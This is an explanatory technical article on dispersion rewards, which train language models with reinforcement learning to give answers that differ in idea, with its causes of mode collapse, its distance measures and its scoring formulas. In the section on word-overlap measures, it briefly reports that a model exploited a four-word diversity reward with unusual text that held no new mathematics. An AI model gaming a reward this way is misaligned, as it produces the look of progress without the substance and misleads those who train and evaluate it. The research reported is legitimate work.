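# Dispersion rewards: training language models to give answers that differ from one another

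## Why trained models repeat one idea, and how a dispersion reward responds

A dispersion reward is a training signal that rewards a language model for giving answers that differ from one another. It addresses repetition, which shows up only when several answers to the same request are compared. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, was asked four times in parallel to suggest just one online store to look at first for a new leather wallet. It answered "Amazon" all four times. Amazon is a sensible answer, but so are Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, and none of them came up. The sampling temperature was 1, which means the model drew each word with exactly the probability it had assigned to it, so the repetition came from the model's own probabilities.

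Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's answers concentrate on a few directions although many good ones exist. A direction is a distinct idea, theme or strategy, so "Try Amazon" and "I'd start with Amazon" are one direction in two wordings. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per prompt from each of twenty models. They used a classifier fitted to human judgements to count how many of the ten were different enough to be worth reading separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 and GPT-4o 2.88. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 at 2 billion parameters and 3.03 at 27 billion. The researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, with eight people answering each prompt. Their answers varied more than those of most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at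 one institution.

The problem persists in newer systems. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, sampled 64 answers per prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found an average of 2.8 distinct ones. *Artificial Hivemind* raises the worry that people who repeatedly read such similar outputs will come to think alike.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text and is later trained with reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model samples several responses to each prompt, which together form the response group; Li and colleagues used eight. Each response gets a numerical reward. For a maths problem, a program can check the final result and return 1 or 0. For a wallet recommendation, which no program can check, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

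Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns these rewards into advantages. The advantage of response $i$ in a group of $n$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in a response with a positive advantage, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, to limit how far a single step moves the model.

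Suppose a model gives four answers to the wallet question. Three name Amazon and get a reward of 0.8, and one names Bellroy and gets 0.7. The mean reward is 0.775, so each Amazon answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the Bellroy answer gets −1.73. The advantages would be the same if Bellroy had scored 0.799, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. Even a tiny difference in reward, including one caused by noise in the reward model, is therefore enough to make Bellroy less likely. The formula uses only the rewards, so it doesn't account for three of the four answers being the same.

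One more term holds the model back. Training keeps a frozen copy from before the run, the reference model, and charges a penalty for moving away from it, since a model that chases reward without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The full objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Li and colleagues set it to 0.001 for chat and to zero for maths.

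### Why a quality reward narrows the answers

One might expect the penalty to protect variety, since the reference model usually has more of it. The objective has an exact solution, though, and the solution offers little protection:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, pull both terms of the objective under one average. What results is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a constant, and that is largest when the two coincide.

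$Z$ cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so their odds after training depend only on their odds under the reference model and the difference in their rewards. Suppose the reference model gives only two ideas, a common one 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Common idea | Rare idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 90% | 10% |
| Common idea ahead by 0.1 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
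| Rare idea ahead by 0.1 | 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| Common idea ahead by 0.1 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Rare idea ahead by 0.1 | 0.001 | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

The second row compares $0.9 \times e^{2}$ with $0.1$. The last two rows use a weak penalty, which is common in practice, and there the idea with the higher reward gets all the probability, whichever idea it is.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves two general results. When two answers start out equally likely, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. When two answers earn the same reward, as all correct answers to a checked problem do, their odds stay at the reference model's odds for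 every $\beta$, so weakening the penalty never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the other. When rewards differ, strengthening the penalty spreads probability over more of the good answers, but it also leaves more on bad ones. On this account, even a perfectly executed run collapses, and more computing power or a better optimiser would only make collapse more reliable.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* offers a competing explanation, which is the direction of the KL divergence. It argues that minimising the "reverse" form, as GRPO does, makes training reinforce the first high-reward solution it finds and stop exploring others, and it proposes approximating the "forward" form instead. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this general intuition holds for models too rigid to fit a distribution with several peaks, but that a flexible model can match such a target under either form, so what matters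 is whether the target has several peaks. In their simulations, the model favoured the same answer whichever direction the penalty took.

Their own language-model experiment suggests that the exact solution is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1.0 for either. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, something during training made them more uneven.

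A toy model shows how training can favor one of two equally good answers. Suppose each answer has one adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of expected reward then changes the score of answer $i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If a common good answer starts at 45%, a rare good one at 5% and bad ones at 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the common answer's score initially rises at a rate of 0.225 and the rare one's at 0.025. The odds favoring the common answer keep growing as long as bad answers have any probability left, and a weak KL penalty reverses this slowly if at all. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts,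 and only with careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it.

The rival accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both predict that training leads to fewer ideas at commonly used values of $\beta$. They differ in that one describes where training would end and the other describes what happens along the way.

The amount of variety lost in a real run depends heavily on the setup. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts, using only a quality reward. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but its number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct four-word sequences hardly changed (93.9% to 92.8%), so the model still varied its wording but had lost variety in its ideas. Leaving out the division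 by the standard deviation raised the number of distinct answers only to 2.28, so that step explains little of the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues saw almost no loss when they ran GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, with a different reward model. It gave 4.01 distinct answers before training and 3.96 after.

### Correcting for probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair that follows directly from the formula. Choose a quality threshold. Among the sampled answers above it, take the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, $z$, and replace the reward of every other good answer $y$ by

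$$R(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the 90/10 example at $\beta = 0.05$, the rare idea receives an extra reward of $0.05 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.11$, which exactly offsets its lower probability under the reference model, so the optimum becomes 50/50. The method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes two lines of code and needs no measure of diversity.

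Many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often on the 1-or-2 task. The gain was smaller on open-ended chat prompts, where the number of distinct answers rose from 4.01 to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and to 4.62 with the forward penalty (standard errors were about 0.25). Diversity measured by meaning ended lower than the untrained model's.

A plausible reason is that MARA corrects for the probability of a *text*. When the answer is a number from 1 to 2, the text and the idea are the same thing, but paragraphs can express the same idea in different words. A long or oddly worded recommendation of Amazon has a low probability under the reference model, so MARA gives it a higher reward even though it still recommends Amazon. Getting more ideas requires comparing the meaning of the answers.

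### Paying for distance

A dispersion reward compares responses within the same group. Training samples the group as usual, gives each response a dispersion score that measures how far it is from its peers (the other members of the group), and gives higher rewards to responses with higher scores. This reward is added to the ordinary reward for quality or scales it, so the model gets the highest reward for a good answer that its other attempts did not already contain.

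Measuring distance between texts usually starts with an embedding, a vector that a separate network computes from a text. The network has learned to place texts of similar meaning in similar directions of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The cosine distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

that is, one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Vectors that point the same way have distance 0, an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5, and a right angle gives 1. Opposite vectors would give 2, but Albalak and colleagues cap the value at 1 so that the score stays between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues do without embeddings and have a classifier count how many peers say something different; their method goes by the name DARLING, for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning.

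If the three Amazon answers and the one Bellroy answer from the earlier example all have the same quality, GRPO on quality alone gives each an advantage of zero, and nothing changes. A dispersion reward can still separate them by scoring each answer on its average distance from the other three. If the Amazon answers are at distance 0 from one another and 0.6 from Bellroy, each Amazon answer scores 0.2 and Bellroy scores 0.6. The group mean is 0.3, so training lowers the probability of Amazon and raises that of Bellroy. Once the group contains two of each, all four score 0.4 and the reward no longer favors either answer.

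An ordinary reward lacks this self-correction. The proofs about collapse assume that $R(y)$ is a fixed number for each answer, whereas an answer's dispersion score falls as the answer becomes popular. In the 90/10 example, adding the average distance to the quality reward, with $\beta$ still at 0.05 and a distance of 0.6 between the two ideas, gives a balance near 58/42 when quality is equal. When the common idea leads by 0.1 in quality, the balance is near 65/35, compared with 98.5/1.5 without the dispersion term. These figures assume that the distance reflects differences between ideas and that both answers are worth having. Gibberish is also far from everything else in the group, so the dispersion term would promote it just as readily if the quality reward did not penalize it enough.

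### Where the method comes from

The idea of rewarding difference is older than language models. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studied evolutionary search, in which a program breeds candidate solutions and keeps the fittest. It argued that a measure of progress can mislead the search. In a maze, for example, the robot closest to the exit may be in a dead end. The paper's alternative, novelty search, dropped the objective and selected candidates for behaving differently. *NOVELEAT*, a project that combined novelty search with an objective, defines the novelty score as a candidate's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in an archive of earlier behaviours. *Abandoning Objectives* found that novelty search significantly outperformed objective-based search in both a maze task and a two-legged walking task.

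A dispersion reward uses the average distance from Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, with two changes. It compares each answer only with the others in the current response group, so the model isn't penalized for repeating an answer it gave a thousand steps ago. It also keeps the quality objective, because people who ask for a story want a good one. Lehman and Stanley have since worked on language models themselves, co-authoring *Creative Priming*.

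The nearer ancestor is *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025). Its example is a prompt for a story about a dog on the moon, which could become an adventure or a study in loneliness. Chung and colleagues used stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt and readers vote on the results. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. They multiplied each pair's contribution by the preferred story's deviation, its average distance from all the other stories for that prompt, so the model learned more from an unusual story that readers liked than from a typical one. With only two stories per prompt, both have the same deviation, so the weighting can't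 favor the more unusual one.

Their best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, matched the diversity of a dataset of human writing, with quality close to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality fell when a prompt had too few stories, but a small change to the objective or better training stories fixed this. The method could only reweight existing stories. Albalak and colleagues later used the same measure in GRPO, where new samples from the model replace the collection of stories and the distance is part of the reward.

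### Which prompts call for variety

A dispersion reward does harm when a question has only one right answer, such as a person's date of birth. If seven of the eight responses in a group are correct, the eighth can differ from them only by being wrong. Variety is useful when someone who has read one answer would still benefit from a second, as with stories and gift ideas. Zhang and colleagues add requests for an opinion, requests for a random choice, such as the roll of a twenty-sided die, and factual questions with several correct answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa. In research, several competing hypotheses are more useful than one hypothesis repeated eight times, since the favourite may be false.

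A competition mathematics problem has one correct result but often several ways to reach it, such as by algebra or by geometry, so a model that tries different strategies is more likely to find one that works. For these problems, a dispersion reward has to be based on differences between the solution paths, while a checker verifies the result.

Anyone who builds a dispersion reward therefore has to select the prompts that allow several valid answers first. Zhang and colleagues found that the vast majority of prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, do not. They had GPT-4o pick out those that do, and its choices agreed with human labels on 85 of 100 prompts. Some prompts with a single right answer therefore probably remain, and on those only the quality reward can keep the model from being rewarded for wrong answers. Albalak and colleagues had a model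 rate each prompt from 0 to 3 for open-endedness, complexity and creative potential, and kept those with a total of at least 6, which left 21,075 for training.

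## Deciding what counts as a different answer

The choice of distance decides what a dispersion reward teaches the model to vary. Take three one-sentence plots, written for a prompt that asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper:

- A: The keeper finds that the ship he guided home was haunted.
- B: A vessel steered safely to harbour turns out to carry ghosts.
- C: The keeper finds that the ship he guided home was stolen.

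B is a paraphrase of A. C shares all but one of its words with A but expresses a new idea. A useful measure would therefore put A and B close together and C far from both. In the table below, the first row is a real calculation, and the other rows are plausible values chosen for illustration.

| Measure | A and B (same idea) | A and C (new idea) | B and C (new idea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four-word sequences not in common | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
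| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Equivalence classifier, when it is right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genre label (horror, horror, thriller) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tone label (all somber) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each plot's score is its average distance from the other two, word overlap and embeddings both give the highest score to B, which adds nothing to A. The classifier and the genre label give the highest score to C. The tone label gives all three the same score, so it has no effect on training here.

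### Word overlap

The measures that need the least compute count shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Li and colleagues tested a reward equal to the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in none of its peers. Another common measure is Self-BLEU, which is based on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a text's n-grams (usually one to four words long) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average of the responses' BLEU scores when each response's peers serve as its references, so a high value means the group is repetitive.

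Neither measure needs a neural network, and both reliably catch copied sentences and stock openings. They fail on synonyms, as with A and B, and on small wording changes that greatly alter the meaning, as with A and C.

Li and colleagues compared the four-word measure with their classifier by multiplying the quality reward by each in turn. With the same training settings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 3.59 distinct answers out of ten under the four-word measure, 5.49 under the classifier and 2.28 under the quality reward alone. The four-word measure therefore recovered some of the lost ideas, at almost the same answer quality. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because the benchmark counts distinct answers with a classifier fitted to the same human labels.

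Their test on competition mathematics avoids that problem because a program checks the results. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone solved 23.4% of problems in one attempt and 53.4% when given 128 attempts per problem. With the four-word measure, the figures were 22.5% and 54.5%, and with a classifier for solution methods they were 26.9% and 61.0%. The four-word measure did worse than the classifier partly because the model learned to exploit it with unusual text that contained no new mathematics.

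Measures based on wording can also miss a collapse in diversity while it happens. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to propose improvements for a public contest in training a language model as fast as possible. During ordinary GRPO training, measures based on wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures based on the type of improvement, such as a new optimiser or a change to the architecture, changed by 18–29%. The average number of types among eight proposals fell from 3.68 to 3.00.

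### Embedding distance

Cosine distance needs one pass of an embedding network per response, and comparing all the pairs then takes almost no compute. It treats many synonyms as similar, and it gives a graded value where a classifier gives a yes or no. Its main weakness is that answers to one prompt share a topic, and the topic determines much of each vector.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and consists of a topic part $t$, common to the whole group, and an individual part $u_i$ at right angles to it:

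$$e_i = \sqrt{c}\;t + \sqrt{1-c}\;u_i$$

where $t$ and $u_i$ also have length 1 and $c$ is the topic's share. The cosine distance is then

$$d(e_i,e_j) = (1-c)\,(1 - u_i\cdot u_j)$$

With $c = 0.7$, two answers that have nothing in common beyond the topic are only 0.3 apart. Shrinking the distances in this way would not by itself change the ranking of pairs. The ranking goes wrong because the individual part mixes the idea with the style. Suppose the idea makes up a share $p$ of the individual part and style makes up the rest, again at right angles. Two answers with the same idea in unrelated styles are then $(1-c)(1-p)$ apart, and two with unrelated ideas in the same style are $(1-c)p$ apart. If $p$ is 0.4, the answers with the same idea are 0.18 apart, while those with unrelated ideas are only 0.12 apart.

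Embeddings can similarly miss differences between long texts. Many embedding networks average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so an idea that takes up one sentence of thirty has little influence on the result. Many also truncate their input. The popular network all-mpnet-base-v2 uses only the first 384 tokens by default, so two long stories that differ only in their endings would get the same vector.

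Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used this network to compare stories written for the same prompt. They report half the usual cosine distance, so the figures here are doubled. Ten stories from Llama-3.1-8B were 0.25 apart on average, and stories by human writers were 0.59 apart. Even the human stories were much closer together than unrelated vectors, which would be 1.0 apart.

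They also tested cosine distance as a reward. Starting from a model with extra training on fiction, they ran GRPO once with cosine distance and once with labels for genre, style, tone and names. The table gives the average number of categories that appeared among ten stories.

| | Genres (of 9) | Styles (of 3) | Tones (of 3) | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.35 |
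| Rewarded for cosine distance | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for labels | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

Rewarding cosine distance moved the stories apart in the embedding space but left them with fewer styles and tones than before. Rewarding different labels produced nearly the same cosine distance without that loss. A model trained on labels will naturally do well when tested on the same labels, so the loss of styles and tones in the middle row is the more informative result.

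Human ratings offer some independent support. Three people rated groups of five stories for diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. A model trained with the method of Chung and colleagues, which weights stories by embedding distance, had the largest cosine distance of all the models compared (0.47), but it scored 2.95 for diversity, while the label-trained model scored 3.87. However, fewer than 2% of the stories from the model trained with Chung and colleagues' method were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality may have lowered its diversity ratings.

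One partial remedy is to remove the shared topic before comparing responses. Researchers have done this in automated safety testing, where every attack in a group pursues the same goal, by removing the shared-goal component from the embeddings. For ordinary prompts, a builder could embed the prompt, subtract the part of each response's vector that points in the same direction, and rescale the remainder to length 1. In the model above, this restores the full range of distances, but the restyled idea still scores higher than the new one, now by 0.6 to 0.4. Subtracting the group's average vector instead is risky. If all eight responses recommend Amazon, the average contains the recommendation, and after rescaling, small differences in wording look like large differences in meaning.

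### A trained equivalence classifier

A classifier can learn from people which differences matter. DARLING, a method by Li and colleagues, uses a classifier that takes two responses and predicts whether they are equivalent, meaning that someone who has read one would gain little from the other. The data come from Zhang and colleagues, who had people compare two responses for each of 1,100 prompts. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 100.

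Zhang and colleagues' original classifier accepted at most 512 tokens. Responses in DARLING's training can be up to 1,024 tokens each, so a pair can be four times the classifier's limit. Li and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier, based on the small network ModernBERT-base, that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. It matched the human label on 78% of the 100 test pairs, compared with 79% for the original, a difference far too small to matter with so few pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini, prompted to make the same judgement, matched the human labels less often. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

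If the classifier's 78% accuracy held during training, it would mislabel about six of the 28 pairs in a group of eight responses. The labels can also contradict one another. For example, the classifier may label A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C, so sorting responses into semantic clusters requires a rule for such cases. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight responses to 120 for sixteen, although each one takes little compute with a network this small.

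The classifier receives the two responses but not the prompt, so its judgment cannot depend on what the user asked for. This matters when two responses give the same answer for different reasons. A model trained with DARLING answered the wallet question with Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but someone who wants to know where to shop would probably call them the same answer.

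### Labels for stories

For longer creative texts, a single verdict of "same" or "different" hides which aspect changed. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos have a language model label each story on separate dimensions:

- **Genre:** one of nine categories, such as fantasy, horror or romance. The researchers derived them from 10,634 books on the website Goodreads, merging genres that overlapped heavily.
- **Style:** descriptive, focused on action, or heavy on dialogue.
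- **Tone:** humorous, somber or neutral.
- **Named entities:** the names in the story, including its main characters, minus any that the prompt supplied.

Two stories differ in genre, style or tone if their labels for it differ. Names have no fixed list of categories, so the measure counts how many other stories in the group use the same names. Labelling requires running a language model on each story, which takes more compute than an embedding, but the compute grows only in proportion to the group size.

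The labels are fairly reliable. On 100 stories, the model's labels matched the combined human judgement in 83% of cases for genre, 82% for tone and 92% for style. Two people agreed with each other about as often (81%, 85% and 89%). Prompted models did poorly at judging equivalence, but deciding whether a second story adds anything to the first is a less clearly defined task than naming the tone of one story.

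Labels miss everything outside the list, which for stories includes the plot. Two somber, descriptive ghost stories count as the same on three dimensions even if they tell unrelated tales, while renaming the characters is enough to make a story look new on the fourth. The list also reflects a judgment about which kinds of variety are worth having. A writer looking for unexpected endings gains little from a model that learned to alternate between romance and horror.

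### Solution strategies and method families

Li and colleagues trained a second classifier for mathematics, where the measure has to compare solution paths. They collected solutions from eight models and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether two solutions used different strategies or differed in a crucial intermediate step. The classifier matched these labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples. This figure isn't comparable with the 78% above, because it measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

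*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model all the solutions to a problem at once and has it assign each to a cluster, instead of comparing them in pairs. Two solutions belong together only if they share both the overall approach and the technique used at each key step. For instance, solutions to $|5x-1| = |3x+2|$ that split the equation into two cases, square both sides, or check each interval where the signs stay the same go into three separate clusters. Wording, tone and the final answer don't count, so a solution with an arithmetic slip stays with the correct solutions that follow the same method instead of being treated as a new approach.

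The instructions also put gibberish, off-topic text and guesses without reasoning in a separate cluster that doesn't count toward diversity. Embedding distance provides no similar way to exclude nonsense.

Clustering all the solutions in one call produces consistent groups, since each solution gets exactly one cluster, but it requires a long input. In their main experiment, Orney and colleagues sampled eight solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, so a single call could contain about 33,000 tokens. They warn that the judge may not be able to compare much longer responses reliably. Their judge was a 4-billion-parameter model, which saves compute but may limit how well it recognises unfamiliar methods.

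If a field already has a list of approaches, labelling each response with its approach is enough to tell different answers apart. Zou and colleagues sort proposals for speeding up training into five categories: system-level changes, optimiser, architecture, attention and loss function. An industrial recommender system had no such list, so a language model extracted the categories from past code changes.

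How fine the categories are matters as much as what they describe. With five families, two unrelated ideas about the optimiser count as the same. If clusters split on every intermediate step, nearly every solution may get its own cluster. The reward is useless at either extreme, because if all responses in a group share one cluster, or each has its own, they all get the same dispersion score and it cancels out of the advantage. A builder can check for this before training by sampling a few hundred groups from the starting model and counting the clusters in each.

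### Matching the measure to the task

The measure should track the differences that a user of the answers would care about. Sometimes a program can detect these without a model. In one of Orney and colleagues' experiments, the task was to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation, and two answers counted as different if the numbers differed. The same approach works for names, dice rolls and other short answers, once the program has removed the surrounding text.

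An equivalence classifier is a reasonable default for recommendations and brief suggestions, since its training data consist of everyday requests. Fiction needs labels for the qualities readers notice, preferably with a separate comparison of plots. Mathematical solutions need to be clustered by strategy, regardless of result, and research proposals need method families narrow enough to separate ideas that a researcher would test separately. Embedding distance is most defensible when the answers are short and similar in form, because style and length then affect it less. Word overlap is best used as an extra check for copied passages.

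Some prompts fix the theme and leave only the treatment free. A request for a funny detective story sets the genre and tone, so rewarding the model for varying them would push it to disobey the prompt. When selecting prompts, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a language model mark whether each one dictates a genre, style or tone, implies one, or leaves it open. The same marks could be used to drop from the reward any label that the prompt already fixes.

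Detailed grading criteria narrow the choice further. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) trains on open-ended prompts that each come with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not. If a rubric requires a first-person account of a storm with a hopeful ending, every good response will share those features. An embedding would then mostly reflect the shared features, and a broad theme label would be the same for every response. For such prompts, the judge should see the rubric and compare only what it leaves open, such as what happens during the storm or what the narrator stands to lose.

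A small test on the actual prompts will show whether a measure works. The builder pairs each of several responses with a paraphrase of it and with a response that people agree has a different idea. If the paraphrases often score as far from the originals as the different ideas do, the reward will encourage rewording.

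## Scoring each response against its peers

A distance measure compares two answers at a time, but GRPO requires one number for each response. Several methods can turn a group's pairwise distances into dispersion scores. Most of them favor the same answers within a single group, but over a whole training run they can lead to different mixes of answers, even with the same distance measure.

For example, a group of six stories for the lighthouse prompt might have four about a haunted ship (theme A), one about smugglers (theme B) and one about the keeper's lost brother (theme C). Two stories are 0.1 apart if they share a theme and 0.6 apart if they don't. All six are equally good, so only dispersion can give them different scores.

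### Averaging over the peers

The most direct score is a response's mean distance to its peers:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

where $n$ is the group size. Albalak and colleagues use it with cosine distance in a method they call Diversified GRPO (DGRPO). A story on theme A has three peers at 0.1 and two at 0.6, so it scores 0.30. The stories on B and C have five peers at 0.6 and score 0.60. The group mean is 0.40, and subtracting it leaves −0.10 for each A story and +0.20 for the other two. Training therefore makes theme A less likely and themes B and C more likely.

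DARLING takes the same average over its classifier's verdicts, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". Li and colleagues illustrate the score with four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of its three peers and scores 2/3, while the other jokes score 1. When the classifier's verdicts sort the group into clean semantic clusters, the formula becomes

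$$D_i = \frac{n - c_i}{n-1}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of responses in the cluster of response $i$, including itself. Each A story scores 0.4, and B and C score 1.0.

If a prompt lists its valid answers, a program can simply count how often each one occurs. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, do this in a method called GAPO. With $L$ valid options, and $f_i$ as the share of the group's valid answers that match answer $i$, the reward is

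$$R_i = 1 - \left(f_i - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

for a valid answer and −1 for an invalid one. If the lighthouse prompt asked the model to pick one of the three themes, each A would get 0.67 and B and C would get 1.17. The term $1/L$ is the same for every valid answer, so it disappears when training subtracts the group mean from an all-valid group. What remains is DARLING's cluster share multiplied by $(n-1)/n$. Even when all the valid answers are identical, each one gets $1/L$, which is still well above the −1 for leaving the list.

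### Distance from the centre and division by similarity

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, measure how far each response lies from the middle of the group. Their method, PPR-GDE, averages the embeddings to get a centre and takes the straight-line distance $u_i$ of each embedding from it. It then rescales these distances so that the closest response scores 0 and the farthest scores 1:

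$$D_i = \frac{u_i - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

If the gap $u_{\max} - u_{\min}$ is below a threshold, every response scores 0 instead.

When embeddings have length 1, the straight-line distance between two of them, squared, is twice their cosine distance. The A stories are then 0.41 from the centre and the B and C stories are 0.82 from it, which rescales to 0 and 1. The same identity gives

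$$u_i^2 = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,D_i^{\text{mean}} - \text{constant}$$

where $D_i^{\text{mean}}$ is the mean cosine distance used in DGRPO. Distance from the centre therefore always ranks the responses in the same order as mean distance, and only the size of the gaps changes. PPR-GDE divides the group into subgroups for this calculation, and the example treats all six stories as one subgroup. Subgroups of two would be useless, because both members are equally far from their midpoint.

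Cao and colleagues tested the score on role-playing, where a model answers questions in the voice of a character. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with the dispersion score gave an average of 2.27 clusters of embeddings, compared with 1.84 without it. The untrained model had 3.28, so the score recovered less than a third of the variety lost in training without it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, work with similarity instead of distance. They divide each response's reward by its total similarity to the group:

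$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \sum_{j\neq i} s(y_i,y_j)}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 0.9 for two stories on the same theme and 0.4 for two on different themes. The 1 in the denominator is a response's similarity to itself. With a quality reward of 1 for every story, each A gets $1/4.5 = 0.22$ and B and C each get $1/3 = 0.33$. The denominator equals $n - (n-1)D_i^{\text{mean}}$, so this formula also ranks answers of equal quality in the same order as mean distance does.

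Chen and colleagues applied it to mathematics, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 problems. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%, and adding it to a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%. Computing the embeddings lengthened each training step by about 6%. The largest gain over ordinary GRPO was 6.7 points on the AIME 2024 competition, which is two of its thirty problems. The benchmarks measure accuracy in one attempt, so they don't show whether the model used a wider range of methods.

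### Distance to the nearest peer

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), ignores all peers except the closest one:

$$D_i = \min_{j\neq i} \frac{d(y_i,y_j)}{2}$$

Halving keeps the score between 0 and 1 and makes comparison easier. Without it, each A story scores 0.1, and B and C each score 0.6.

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses the minimum so that a single outlier can't dominate the group's score while several responses settle on one theme. If C moves to a distance of 1.0 from everything else, the mean distance of each A story rises from 0.30 to 0.38, although the A stories are as repetitive as before. Their distance to the nearest peer stays at 0.1. In GRPO, this inflation does less harm than it might seem, because B's score also rises by 0.08 and the comparison between A and B doesn't change.

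The minimum can also fail to reward the less common theme. Suppose the group contains four stories on A and two on B. Every story now has a close match, so all six score 0.1 and the reward doesn't favor B. Mean distance still gives each B story 0.50 and each A story 0.30. The nearest-peer score favors a theme only when it occurs once in the group, so it is a weak signal when groups are large and themes are few.

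### What the scores do to one group

The table gives the scores for the original group of four A stories, one B and one C.

| Score | Each A | B and C | A minus group mean | B and C minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (DGRPO) | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Share of peers in other clusters (DARLING) | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Nearest peer (MoDA, without halving) | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
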